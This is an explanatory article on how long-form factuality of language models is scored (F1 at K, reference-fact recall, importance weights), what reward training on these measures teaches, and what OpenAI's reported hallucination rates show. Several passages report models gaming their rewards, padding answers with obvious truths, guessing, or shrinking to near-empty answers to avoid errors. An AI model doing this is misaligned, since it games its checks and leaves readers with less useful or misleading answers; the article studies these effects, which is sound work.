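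Because the median depends on which models are in the group, adding a model can change every other model's score. Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies with five values of K, each from a group of models they had evaluated. K was 29 for a group of one model and 5 for a group of twelve, five of which were versions of the model that answered in a few words. For identical text, the untrained model's F1 at K was 0.33 when K was 29 and 0.44 when K was 5. Adding one model to the group they finally chose would have raised K from 20 to 23 on biographies and removed the only statistically significant gain among the models that answered at length.

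The ranking of the models hardly changed as K moved from 5 to 29. The order stayed the same on biographies, and on general requests only two nearly equal models changed places or tied. But all the models were versions of one base model, and most wrote between 23 and 30 claims per biography. Rankings are less stable when answers differ in length. For example, the terse answer about Curie ranks first of the four at K = 2, with a score of 1.00, but last at K = 3, with 0.80.

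*Learning to Reason for Factuality* rejects recall at K because the measure divides by a "semi-arbitrary constant" that doesn't reflect how many claims an answer should have. The paper instead reports precision and the average number of supported claims. Neither number depends on a choice of K, but anyone comparing two systems has to decide how many extra supported claims are worth a point of precision.

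### One K for questions of every size

One question may need three facts and another sixty. If K is 20 for both, a perfect answer to the first, with three true claims, scores 0.26. An answer to the second with 20 true claims and no errors scores 1.00, although it leaves out two thirds of the facts needed. Setting K by type of question helps only if the questions within a type are similar, and shared conversations with ChatGPT range from quick queries to requests for long explanations.

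Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1 at K favours longer outputs. On questions with short answers, models that reply briefly lose points if other models add background information, because that information raises K for everyone. In their tests, an older version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per response and averaged 56.0 out of 100, while a newer version wrote about 9 sentences and averaged 43.5. They attribute the newer version's low score to its shorter responses. If its users preferred short answers, the update could have been an improvement.

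### Padding and guessing

Any true claim counts towards K, even if it is uninformative. Padding an answer that has fewer than K true claims can therefore raise both precision and recall. Adding ten obvious truths to the ordinary answer raises its precision from 80% to 90%, but raises its F1 at 20 from 0.53 to 0.90. A filter such as CORE, if it worked as intended, would remove them and return the score to 0.53.

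The score also rewards guesses. While an answer has fewer than K true claims, adding a claim raises its expected score whenever the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score. The ordinary answer scores 0.53 at K = 20, so adding a claim with a 30% chance of being true would raise its expected score slightly. The same claim would lower its expected precision from 80% to about 75%. This matters most when developers train models on the score, because a model that is short of facts can raise its score by stating things that are probably false.

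Once an answer has K true claims, recall can't rise any further, so only precision matters. A new claim then helps only if it is more likely to be true than the existing claims are on average. The full answer about Curie has a precision of 90%. At K = 20, adding an interesting detail with an 85% chance of being true would slightly lower its expected score, while adding 30 obviously true claims would raise the score from 0.95 to 0.97.

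A higher K delays this point but makes padding below it more rewarding. Responses can still exceed a high K. One of the models that Amatya and colleagues trained wrote up to 253 claims in a response when K was 100.

### Recall against a list of facts

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by listing the facts an answer should contain and checking which ones appear. For some tasks the list already exists. In *Precise Information Control*, the model receives a set of claims and must write a text containing exactly those claims, so K is the size of the set. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) counts a claim in a response as supported only if the facts in an expected answer back it up, so a true and useful addition counts against the response.

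Checking whether an answer includes each listed fact is safer than counting its supported claims and dividing by K. If an answer restates one fact from a list of ten ten times, counting claims could give it 100% recall, while checking each fact gives it 10%.

Obvious truths barely raise F1 either, unless they are on the reference list. Suppose the ordinary answer about Curie covers half of that list. Adding ten obvious truths that aren't on it leaves recall at 50% and raises F1 from 0.62 to 0.64, because the additions improve precision.

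For open questions, someone has to write the list. *VeriFact* (2025) includes FactRBench, a benchmark that supplies reference facts and supporting evidence for 1,096 prompts. Jafari and colleagues build their lists automatically, in four steps:

1. A search retrieves documents about the question, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google for LongFact.
2. A language model extracts short factual statements from each passage, and a clustering step merges duplicates.
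3. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic.
4. The program ranks the facts by their combined ratings and keeps those that fit a fixed budget or pass a threshold.

Another language model then checks whether the claims in a response state or clearly imply each fact on the list. It has to judge from the claims alone. Recall is the share of listed facts that the response covers.

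Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact questions and 200 questions from LongForm, a dataset whose questions a language model wrote to fit existing documents. The LongFact lists averaged 7.4 facts. The table shows the results for those questions, with every fact counting equally.

| Model | Claims per reference fact | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
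| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 35.9% | 30.3% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 34.4% | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 | 36.5% | 34.7% | 30.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.6 | 35.5% | 37.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.2 | 38.6% | 42.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.1 | 28.6% | 44.4% | 30.4% |

Gemini wrote about 60 claims per response and GPT-4o mini about 38, but Gemini's recall was less than 2 points higher and its precision was 10 points lower. Most of Gemini's additional claims evidently weren't on the list. Recall at K would not have shown this because it credits any true claim.

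Across the three sets of questions, the number of claims per reference fact ranged from 1.4 to 8.1. Recall was much lower on biographies (3% to 11%) and LongForm (4% to 9%) than on LongFact. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are better at precision than at recall. That holds for every model on biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision.

Jafari and colleagues report suspiciously low precision on biographies, from 6% to 14%, with 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Amatya and colleagues measured 35% for the same model when they checked biographies against web search results and 14% when they used passages from the subject's Wikipedia article. Jafari and colleagues checked claims only against the documents they had retrieved, so they probably counted many true claims as unsupported. A short or incomplete set of documents lowers precision in this way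 and also determines which facts go on the list.

### Giving important facts more weight

A list treats a scientist's main discovery and her childhood address as equals unless the evaluator gives them different weights. Jafari and colleagues convert each 1-to-5 rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine relevance and salience into an importance score. In their main version the two ratings count equally. Then:

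weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts ÷ total importance of all listed facts

Suppose a list has four central facts, rated 5 for both relevance and salience, and six minor ones, rated 2 for both. Each central fact has an importance of 2 and each minor one 0.5, for a total of 11. An answer that covers only the central facts has an unweighted recall of 40% and a weighted recall of 73%. An answer that covers only the minor facts has an unweighted recall of 60% and a weighted recall of 27%, so weighting reverses the ranking of the two answers.

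Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues use importance labels instead of numerical weights. A language model marks each claim in a response as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it is true. For recall, another step builds a list of facts from source documents and marks each one vital or okay. The evaluator can then measure precision and recall on the vital items alone, or flag any response that has a wrong vital claim or omits a vital fact.

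They tested these measures on their answers with a falsified key fact, such as the one about Geronimo, and on a second set with that fact removed instead. Some questions had a single answer, such as the number of planets in the solar system. The results for those were:

| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
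| Recall of all listed facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Responses with a wrong vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Responses missing a vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

Removing the key fact has almost no effect on either kind of precision, because precision depends only on what the answer contains. Recall falls, and falls further when only vital facts count. Part of the fall may come from how the test was built, because the model that removed the key fact also removed other material, leaving about 17 claims per answer on average instead of 22. In the Geronimo example, it deleted the whole first sentence, including his band and his role as a medicine man.

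Falsifying the key fact lowers precision on vital claims by 24 points but FActScore by 6. Counting responses with a wrong vital claim best separates the falsified answers from the originals, but it also flags 45% of the originals. Some of those must contain real errors, and the checker probably flagged others by mistake, so a single flag is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

The labels are much less useful for open-ended requests such as biographies. Precision on vital claims fell by 7 points when the key fact was false, about the same drop as for FActScore. The lists had almost ten vital facts each, compared with three for questions with a single answer, and 87% of the original answers missed at least one. Removing another fact raised this to only 91%, so flagging answers that lack a vital fact doesn't separate good answers from bad ones.

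### Who decides what belongs on the list

Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography. A student preparing a talk on Curie might need her discoveries and both Nobel Prizes, while someone writing a museum label might need her dates and a single achievement. A list of required facts that suits one of them would penalise a good answer for the other.

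An automatic list depends first on the documents supplied. Wanner and colleagues note that a response gets high recall only if it matches the content of those documents, which is unlikely for subjects that people have written a lot about. An answer that draws on different but equally good sources will look incomplete.

Jafari and colleagues tell the model that extracts facts to choose ones that offer new insights or something unusual about the topic, and to avoid general statements. This keeps padding off the list, but it could also leave out ordinary facts that a reader would expect and include curiosities that a good answer would skip. These instructions may be one reason recall on biographies was so low.

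The definition of importance also affects recall. When Jafari and colleagues cut each list to its single top fact, ranking by relevance alone often gave lower recall than ranking by relevance and salience combined. Ranking by salience alone gave about the same recall as the combined score, and sometimes slightly more. Models' answers seem to start with the most prominent fact about a subject, so they look more complete when measured against a list of prominent facts than against a list of facts chosen for relevance to the question.

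People can set the weights instead. The labels "vital" and "okay" come from a 2003 competition for question-answering systems, and later researchers graded facts by combining several assessors' judgments. Using human assessors is slower than asking a language model, but it shows how much people disagree. Wanner and colleagues leave open how to choose the weights, which would require evidence about users' preferences and might differ by topic. They also tried weights that decline steadily down the ranking, but kept these out of their main measures because the method assumes that every fact is strictly more important than the next.

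Recall measures are also hard to validate. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks for factual recall don't include responses labelled for completeness, because they are designed to evaluate models, not measures. The paper therefore tests its own measures on datasets with weak labels, which can show whether a score points in the right direction but not whether an answer that scores 60% covers 60% of what it should.

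## What models learn when trained on each measure

Developers can also train a model to write answers that score well on a factuality measure. This makes padding and terseness more of a problem. Jiang and colleagues deliberately tuned models to pad their answers, but a model can also learn to be padded or terse without anyone intending it.

### From a measure to a reward

Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same question. The developer scores both answers and adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring one more likely and the other less likely. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and developers typically collect the pairs once, before training starts.

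In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. Recent studies mostly use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a question and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

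Suppose the four answers about Marie Curie form such a group. The table shows how far each answer scores above or below the group average under three possible rewards.

| Answer | Per-claim precision | 1 if no claim is false, otherwise 0 | F1 at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| Padded | 0 | −0.25 | +0.26 |
| Terse | +0.10 | +0.75 | −0.46 |
| Full | 0 | −0.25 | +0.31 |

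Rewarding a low share of false claims or a low rate of flawed responses pushes the model towards short answers. F1 at 20 pushes it towards full answers and, almost as strongly, padded ones. This can happen even if the model has no information about how answers are scored. If short answers happen to have a smaller share of false claims, they tend to score above average, and over thousands of questions the answers get shorter. The model can also learn to add obvious truths, because each one lowers the share of claims that are false.

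### Rewarding per-claim precision

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had a language model write ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people, and set aside 59 of the people for testing. One version of the method used FActScore to choose the better biography in each pair. *Ever* (2023), which used this version as a baseline, describes pairing each biography with every other one about the same person. That makes 45 pairs per person, or up to 13,320 for the 296 people in the training set.

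Without its length penalty, FActScore would give the short answer about Curie a higher score than the full one, so training on pairs ranked this way can teach a model to write less.

The source of the preferred answers also matters. In *FLAME* (2024), tuning a model on its own answers, ranked by FActScore, made it more factual. When the preferred answers came from a version of the model that could look up documents, the tuned model made more false claims than a model with only ordinary fine-tuning, likely because it learned to state details it didn't know.

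*Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) tested several preference-tuning algorithms on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Nearly all raised its FActScore on biographies, the type of text it had trained on, but they did poorly on other kinds of question. A higher FActScore can mean that a model has become more accurate or only that it writes less, so these gains are hard to interpret without knowing how many claims the model made.

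*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* does report that number. It uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample texts, so there is no reward. Each model wrote ten answers about each subject, and a splitter divided them into claims. A filter removed the doubtful claims, another model joined the rest into new sample texts, and the original model trained on those. If no claims were left, the sample text was a refusal.

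One filter compared claims with a reference document. Another used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. As a control, a third filter kept claims at random. For biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct, the results were:

| Training texts | Precision | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
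| Claims that match the reference document | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Claims that the probe accepts | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The random filter uses no information about which claims are true, yet it produced about half of the largest gain. That half must come mostly from shorter answers and more refusals. With the probe, true claims per answer fell from roughly 19 to 8. The study trimmed every training set to the same number of claims per text, which makes the filters comparable but also trains every model to give shorter answers.

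The probe also tended to accept vaguer claims. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, it accepted "Von Raumer died" and "Raumer published books" but not his professorship at Halle, which the reference document supported. The human ratings of detail mentioned earlier covered 100 biographies by the probe-trained model and averaged 0.95 out of 2, or 1.15 without the 17 refusals. One biography that scored 0 reads, in full, "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." The annotators did not rate the untrained model's biographies, so it is unknown how much detail was lost, although the paper describes those biographies as always quite detailed.

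The effects carried over to other subjects. After training on biographies with the probe, Mistral wrote 24 claims about each medical term instead of 66, and its precision rose from 35% to 54%. Part of the effect that carried over may simply be a tendency to write less.

*Factuality on Demand* (2026) fine-tunes a model on sample answers about 500 subjects, each labelled with a target level of factuality, so that users can state the percentage they want in their request. It measures both precision and the number of facts, which shows how many facts the answers lose under a stricter target.

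### Adding rewards for detail and relevance

A precision reward doesn't always shorten answers much. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, after some supervised fine-tuning, on a reward with three parts:

reward = true claims ÷ (all claims + 1) + λ × log(1 + true claims) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

The first part is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which prevents division by zero and penalises very short answers. The terse answer about Curie scores 0.67 and the full answer 0.87, although the terse one has higher precision.

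The second part rewards detail. The third comes from a language model that compares the answer with a reference model's answer, and is meant to catch irrelevant or unhelpful text. λ and μ are the weights of the second and third parts. With μ at 0.1, winning the comparison adds as much reward as 10 points of precision. With λ at 0.01, going from 10 to 40 true claims adds only as much as about 1.3 points.

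The next table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | All claims | True claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 45.6 | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 40.1 | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 48.8 | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 39.8 | 29.0 | 54.4% |
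| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 45.6 | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 61.2 | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version trained on precision and detail has the best precision and the second-highest number of true claims, but the worst win rate. It would also score higher on F1 at K than the version trained on precision and relevance, since it has higher precision and more true claims. The extra claims were mostly general statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

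The relevance judge fixed most of this, but precision was 1.6 points lower than with the precision-only reward. When the reward also included a small detail term, the model wrote as many claims as before training, but the number of unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 12.8. Increasing the weight on detail tenfold brought the irrelevant material back.

Controlling length alone did not work as well. The same study also tried DPO on pairs of answers that differed in length by no more than 10%, so that the model couldn't learn to prefer the shorter one. Precision rose to 67.8% and true claims to 25.7, but the win rate was only 37.8%. A model trained on pairs of similar length can still learn to replace useful claims with safe ones.

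The study used VeriScore for both training and evaluation, though with different language models running it, and had no human validation. Some of the gain could therefore come from the trained model learning what VeriScore accepts.

### Rewarding responses with no errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained the reasoning models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with an all-or-nothing reward. They collected up to ten web pages for each question in advance. During training, a search step picked out relevant passages, and a language model compared them with the whole response without splitting it into claims. The reward was 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

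This reward doesn't penalize claims that the passages don't mention, so it is more lenient than a per-response error rate that counts unsupported claims. The leniency probably helps, because GRPO learns from score differences within a group and would have nothing to learn from if every long answer scored 0.

A response with no claims always earns 1, and so does "I don't know". To counter this, Chen, Asai and colleagues added a KL penalty, which grows as the model's word choices move away from those of the original model:

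training objective = reward − β × divergence from the original model

In one test with β set to 0.001, the model earned its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Training used 0.003 for the 4B model but 0.001 for the 8B model, so the right value probably depends on the model.

The penalty lowers the score of a model that shortens everything, so the model does better to drop its most doubtful claims first. If errors are independent, removing a claim with a 50% chance of being false doubles the chance of a response with no false claims, while removing one with a 1% chance multiplies it by only 1.01.

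The results fit this account. On biographies, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's claims per response fell from 30.0 to 13.6 after training, while its true claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Precision rose from 23.8% to 54.2%. The main results don't include the share of error-free responses, which is what the reward targets. The biographies still averaged about 5 unsupported claims each, so most probably contain at least one.

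General helpfulness also changed little. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests scored by a language model, Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted score went from 54.7 to 53.9. A version trained on VeriScore fell to 42.2, although its precision on biographies rose to 48.3%. It tended to write trivially true, high-level statements. This comparison appears to leave out the relevance judge from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, so it shows the effect of a precision reward without that safeguard.

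Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute their method's success to judging the response as a whole and giving an all-or-nothing reward. Three variants did worse on helpfulness: VeriScore cut off at 0.5, the share of claims without a contradiction, and a 0-to-10 rating of the whole response. However, the team's rule to stop training when a model lost more than 10% on any general benchmark may explain some of the stability.

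### Rewarding precision and recall together

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* rewards a model for covering the facts on a checklist. For each training question, the base model (the version not trained to follow instructions) wrote eight answers, and a checker compared their claims with Wikipedia. The checklist contained the supported claims, without duplicates or unimportant facts. Checklists for Qwen2.5-14B averaged 11 facts.

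The reward has three main parts:

- Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly.
- Checklist precision is the share of checklist facts the answer gets right, out of those it gets right or contradicts.
- Truthfulness is the average score that a separate model gives to all the answer's claims for how likely they are to be true.

Adding obvious truths can still raise an answer's average truthfulness. A small reward from a model trained on human preferences limits this padding, as does a length penalty that starts at 850 tokens and reaches its maximum at 2,048.

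On LongFact, precision rose from 68.5% to 70.4%, and recall at 64 rose from 61% to 78%. That means at least 50 true claims per response after training, compared with at least 39 before. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, precision rose from 43.5% to 55.2% and recall at 32 from 66% to 68%. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's LongFact answers 95% of the time, but it was instructed to judge factuality and comprehensiveness. Judging comprehensiveness tends to favour longer answers, so this result doesn't show that readers would find the trained model's answers more helpful.

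Training without the reward's truthfulness term raised LongFact recall to 73% but lowered precision to 67.2%. With truthfulness as the only term, LongFact precision reached 79.3%, but LongWiki recall and the LongFact win rate both dropped to 37%.

The study also trained models with FActScore as the reward, and concludes that this consistently sacrifices recall for precision. But recall on LongFact rose slightly, from 61% to 63%, and the drop appears mainly on LongWiki, from 66% to 53%. That drop is doubtful because the study reports an F1 of 0.54, and an F1 averaged over responses can't exceed the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, which is 0.50 here.

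Adding the number of claims to the FActScore reward had a clearer effect. For a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, training on FActScore alone left LongFact recall at about 41%, while adding the claim count raised it to 65%. Precision was 2 points lower, at 75.7%, and the win rate rose from 30% to 70%.

### How the rewards compare

The precision figures below come from different models, questions and checkers, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

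| Training signal and model | Extra term | Claims per response | Precision | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered claims, Mistral-7B | None | Much shorter (63 to 11) | 30% to 77% | Not measured |
| Precision, Llama-3.1-8B | None | Slightly shorter (46 to 40) | 45% to 70% | Worse |
| Precision, Llama-3.1-8B | Detail and relevance | Stable (46 to 46) | 45% to 67% | About the same |
| No contradictions, Qwen3-8B | KL penalty | Shorter (30 to 14), same number of true claims | 24% to 54% | About the same |
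| FActScore, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | Number of claims | Longer (true claims from at least 26 to at least 42) | 76% to 76% | Better, by a judge of comprehensiveness |
| Checklist, Qwen2.5-14B | Truthfulness and length penalty | Longer (true claims from at least 39 to at least 50) | 69% to 70% | Better, by the same kind of judge |

Chen, Asai and colleagues' main results don't include a claim count for the model trained on VeriScore, so it is unclear how much of its 24-point gain on biographies came from better accuracy and how much from saying less. Its drop on AlpacaEval suggests that its answers became worse for readers in some way.

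## What published error rates show

Most of the figures so far come from academic studies, many of which tested small open models. OpenAI publishes similar figures for the models behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025 it has changed both its test prompts and its definition of a flawed response, so readers need to check both before comparing reports.

### GPT-5 on ordinary ChatGPT traffic

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI let the models browse the web and ran its automatic grader on their answers to prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the results for the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor o3, and for the faster gpt-5-main and its predecessor GPT-4o.

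The chart shows the share of claims that are false, the share of responses with at least one major error, and the number of correct claims per response. Dividing the number of correct claims by per-claim precision gives the total number of claims per response. That total can then be used to predict how many responses would contain at least one error of any kind if errors were independent.

| Model | Correct claims per response | All claims per response | False-claim share | Responses with any error, if independent | Responses with a major error |
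|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.2 | 7.5 | 4.5% | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 12.7% | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 5.9 | 6.5 | 9.6% | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 7.8 | 12.9% | 66% | 20.6% |

The published rates of flawed responses are far below the predicted ones, both because errors cluster and because OpenAI counted only major errors. Clustering alone can't plausibly explain the gap. gpt-5-thinking makes about 0.34 false claims per response. If all of them were major, they would fall in the 4.8% of its responses that OpenAI counted as flawed, at about 7 per flawed response. Its average response has only 7.5 claims, so nearly every claim in a flawed response of average length would have to be false.

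If errors didn't cluster, the published rates would mean that about one false claim in seven is major for gpt-5-thinking and about one in five for the other three models. Errors probably do cluster somewhat, as they did in the study of legal questions, so the true proportions are likely higher.

Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking has a 65% lower false-claim share and 78% fewer responses with a major error. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main has a 26% lower false-claim share and 44% fewer such responses. Flawed responses fell more than the false-claim share partly because the new models give shorter answers, with about 15% fewer claims than the models they replaced. gpt-5-main also gives 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o.

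OpenAI doesn't report F1 at K, but we can estimate it roughly from the averages by treating every response as average. At K = 10, gpt-5-thinking and o3 both score 0.82. GPT-4o scores 0.76 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scores 0.71, even though gpt-5-main has the lower error rate on both of OpenAI's measures. At K = 5 the order reverses, with 0.95 for gpt-5-main and 0.93 for GPT-4o, so whether the update was an improvement on this measure depends on how many facts ChatGPT users want.

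The share of claims that are false is also easy to confuse with the share of responses that contain an error. GPT-5's reported error rate of 9.6% is a share of claims, but *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), a news article, says the model makes incorrect claims 9.6% of the time and concludes that roughly one response in ten could contain hallucinations. The share of responses with any error must be at least 11.6%, because that many contain a major error, and it would be 48% if errors were independent.

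The grader disagreed with human judges on a quarter of the claims, so the 4.5% rate could easily be off by a few percentage points. The gap between the two models' rates, 4.5% and 12.7%, is more reliable because the same grader scored both.

### The same models on other prompts

OpenAI also tested the models on LongFact's questions and FActScore's requests for biographies, using o3 to check the answers, including its own. The rates with web access are in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, and those without it are in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Each rate below is the share of claims that were false.

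| Prompts | Web access | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT traffic | Yes | 4.5% | 12.7% |
| LongFact, concepts | Yes | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | Yes | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Biographies | Yes | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| LongFact, concepts | No | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| LongFact, objects | No | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| Biographies | No | 3.7% | 24.2% |

With web access, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims are false on ChatGPT traffic, compared with under 1% on each of the public question sets. Real conversations may be harder to answer, or the grader for the ChatGPT test may be stricter, since it looked for minor errors as well as major ones.

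OpenAI gives only per-claim error rates for the public sets, following the original papers. If each LongFact answer had 50 claims, each claim had a 0.8% chance of being false, and errors were independent, about a third of the answers would contain at least one false claim.

The rates of false claims and flawed responses are about the same on SimpleQA, a set of questions with short answers, because each response makes about one claim. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of these questions correctly and 40% wrongly, and declined to answer about 5%. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined about half. A buyer who compared only the rates of wrong answers would choose the smaller model, even though it answered far fewer questions correctly.

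### GPT-5.2 and a change of wording

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) tests GPT-5.2 the same way, with prompts that resemble ChatGPT traffic and a response rate that counts only major errors. With browsing, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were false in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays and current events. OpenAI concluded that the model performed as well as its predecessor overall, or slightly better.

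OpenAI's launch announcement reported a more impressive-sounding result, that responses with errors were 30% less common than for GPT-5.1 Thinking on a set of queries from ChatGPT. The models had a search tool and used the maximum reasoning effort, which many users wouldn't choose. OpenAI also warned that claim-level error rates are far lower than response-level ones.

### More claims in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

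OpenAI reported both rates when it announced GPT-5.4 in March 2026, but it used a different set of prompts, taken from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's on these prompts, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain any errors. The rate for responses now counted minor errors as well as major ones.

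OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) uses the same kind of prompts and shows a wider gap. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, while its responses contain an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

OpenAI probably meant that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be false, the kind of comparison it made in the GPT-5.4 announcement, and the estimates below assume this. Taken literally, the wording about correctness means that per-claim precision rose by a factor of 1.23, which is possible only if GPT-5.4's precision was 81% or lower. If it was 70%, GPT-5.5's would be 86%, and the share of false claims would have fallen by more than half.

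OpenAI doesn't give the number of claims in the text of either report, but we can estimate its growth from the two error rates. If errors are rare, the number of claims per response grows by the ratio of the models' flawed-response rates divided by the ratio of their false-claim shares. GPT-5.4 has 0.82 times as many flawed responses as GPT-5.2 and 0.67 times the false-claim share, so its responses would have 0.82 ÷ 0.67 = 1.22 times as many claims.

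The estimated increase in claims per response is smaller if errors are common. Suppose half of GPT-5.2's responses contained an error and errors were independent. An 18% reduction brings that to 41%. By the formula, the average number of false claims per response must then have fallen 24%, from 0.69 to 0.53. Since each claim was 33% less likely to be false, the number of claims per response must have risen by about 14%.

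| Earlier model's responses with an error | Growth in claims, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Growth in claims, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | 22% | 26% |
| 50% | 14% | 24% |
| 80% | −1% | 21% |

If 80% of GPT-5.2's responses contained an error, the gap between 33% and 18% could arise without any increase in the number of claims per response. A rate that high is possible because OpenAI chose prompts that had produced errors before. The gap for GPT-5.5 is harder to explain without longer answers, which supports OpenAI's account.

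Clustering could change these estimates. If GPT-5.4 corrected some but not all of the errors in badly flawed responses, its share of false claims would fall faster than its share of flawed responses, even if response length stayed the same. An 18% drop in the number of false claims per flawed response would be enough to explain the difference.

Answer lengths on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, give conflicting evidence about the estimate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that average length rose from 2,676 characters for GPT-5.2 to 3,311 for GPT-5.4, a 24% increase that fits the estimate well. But OpenAI recalculated its results for the GPT-5.5 card with an updated version of the test, and in those results GPT-5.4's answers are 14% shorter than GPT-5.2's (2,275 characters against 2,645). GPT-5.5's answers are 2% longer than GPT-5.4's on the same test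 and about 15% longer on a version for clinicians. Character counts are also only a rough guide to the number of claims, since a model can fit more facts into the same space.

More claims can be good for readers. Suppose GPT-5.4 wrote 10 claims per response and 5% were false. GPT-5.5 would then write about 12.5 claims, of which 3.85% were false. Its average response would contain 12.0 true claims instead of 9.5, and about the same number of false ones (0.48 instead of 0.50). Whether this is better depends on how informative the extra claims are, which neither rate measures.

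Combining the two comparisons gives GPT-5.5 a 48% lower share of false claims than GPT-5.2, but only 20% fewer flawed responses. If OpenAI used the same prompts and grader both times, a company could truthfully advertise either number.

### Reports since May 2026

OpenAI makes separate Instant models, which answer quickly. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests on three sets of prompts: ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts, conversations that users flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. For each set, OpenAI measured the share of claims that were false and the share of responses with at least one error. It warned that the results don't reflect typical use.

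The publicly reported figures were per-claim. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the medical, legal and financial questions, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on the flagged conversations. The share of flawed responses probably fell by less, since GPT-5.5 Instant's answers on HealthBench were 11% longer than its predecessor's.

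In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replaced the false-claim share with a new measure for flagged conversations. The card now reports whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often.

The rate at which a model repeats a known error depends less on answer length than the other rates do. Adding thirty obvious truths to an answer would not hide the flagged error, and adding thirty new claims would be unlikely to reproduce it. A short answer can still do well by leaving out the subject the earlier model got wrong. The measure also doesn't count new mistakes, so OpenAI needs the per-response rate as well.

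The August update used the same three sets of prompts and the same two rates. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the new version of Sol had roughly 60% lower "factual error rates" than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. Luna, a smaller model, had rates more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets.

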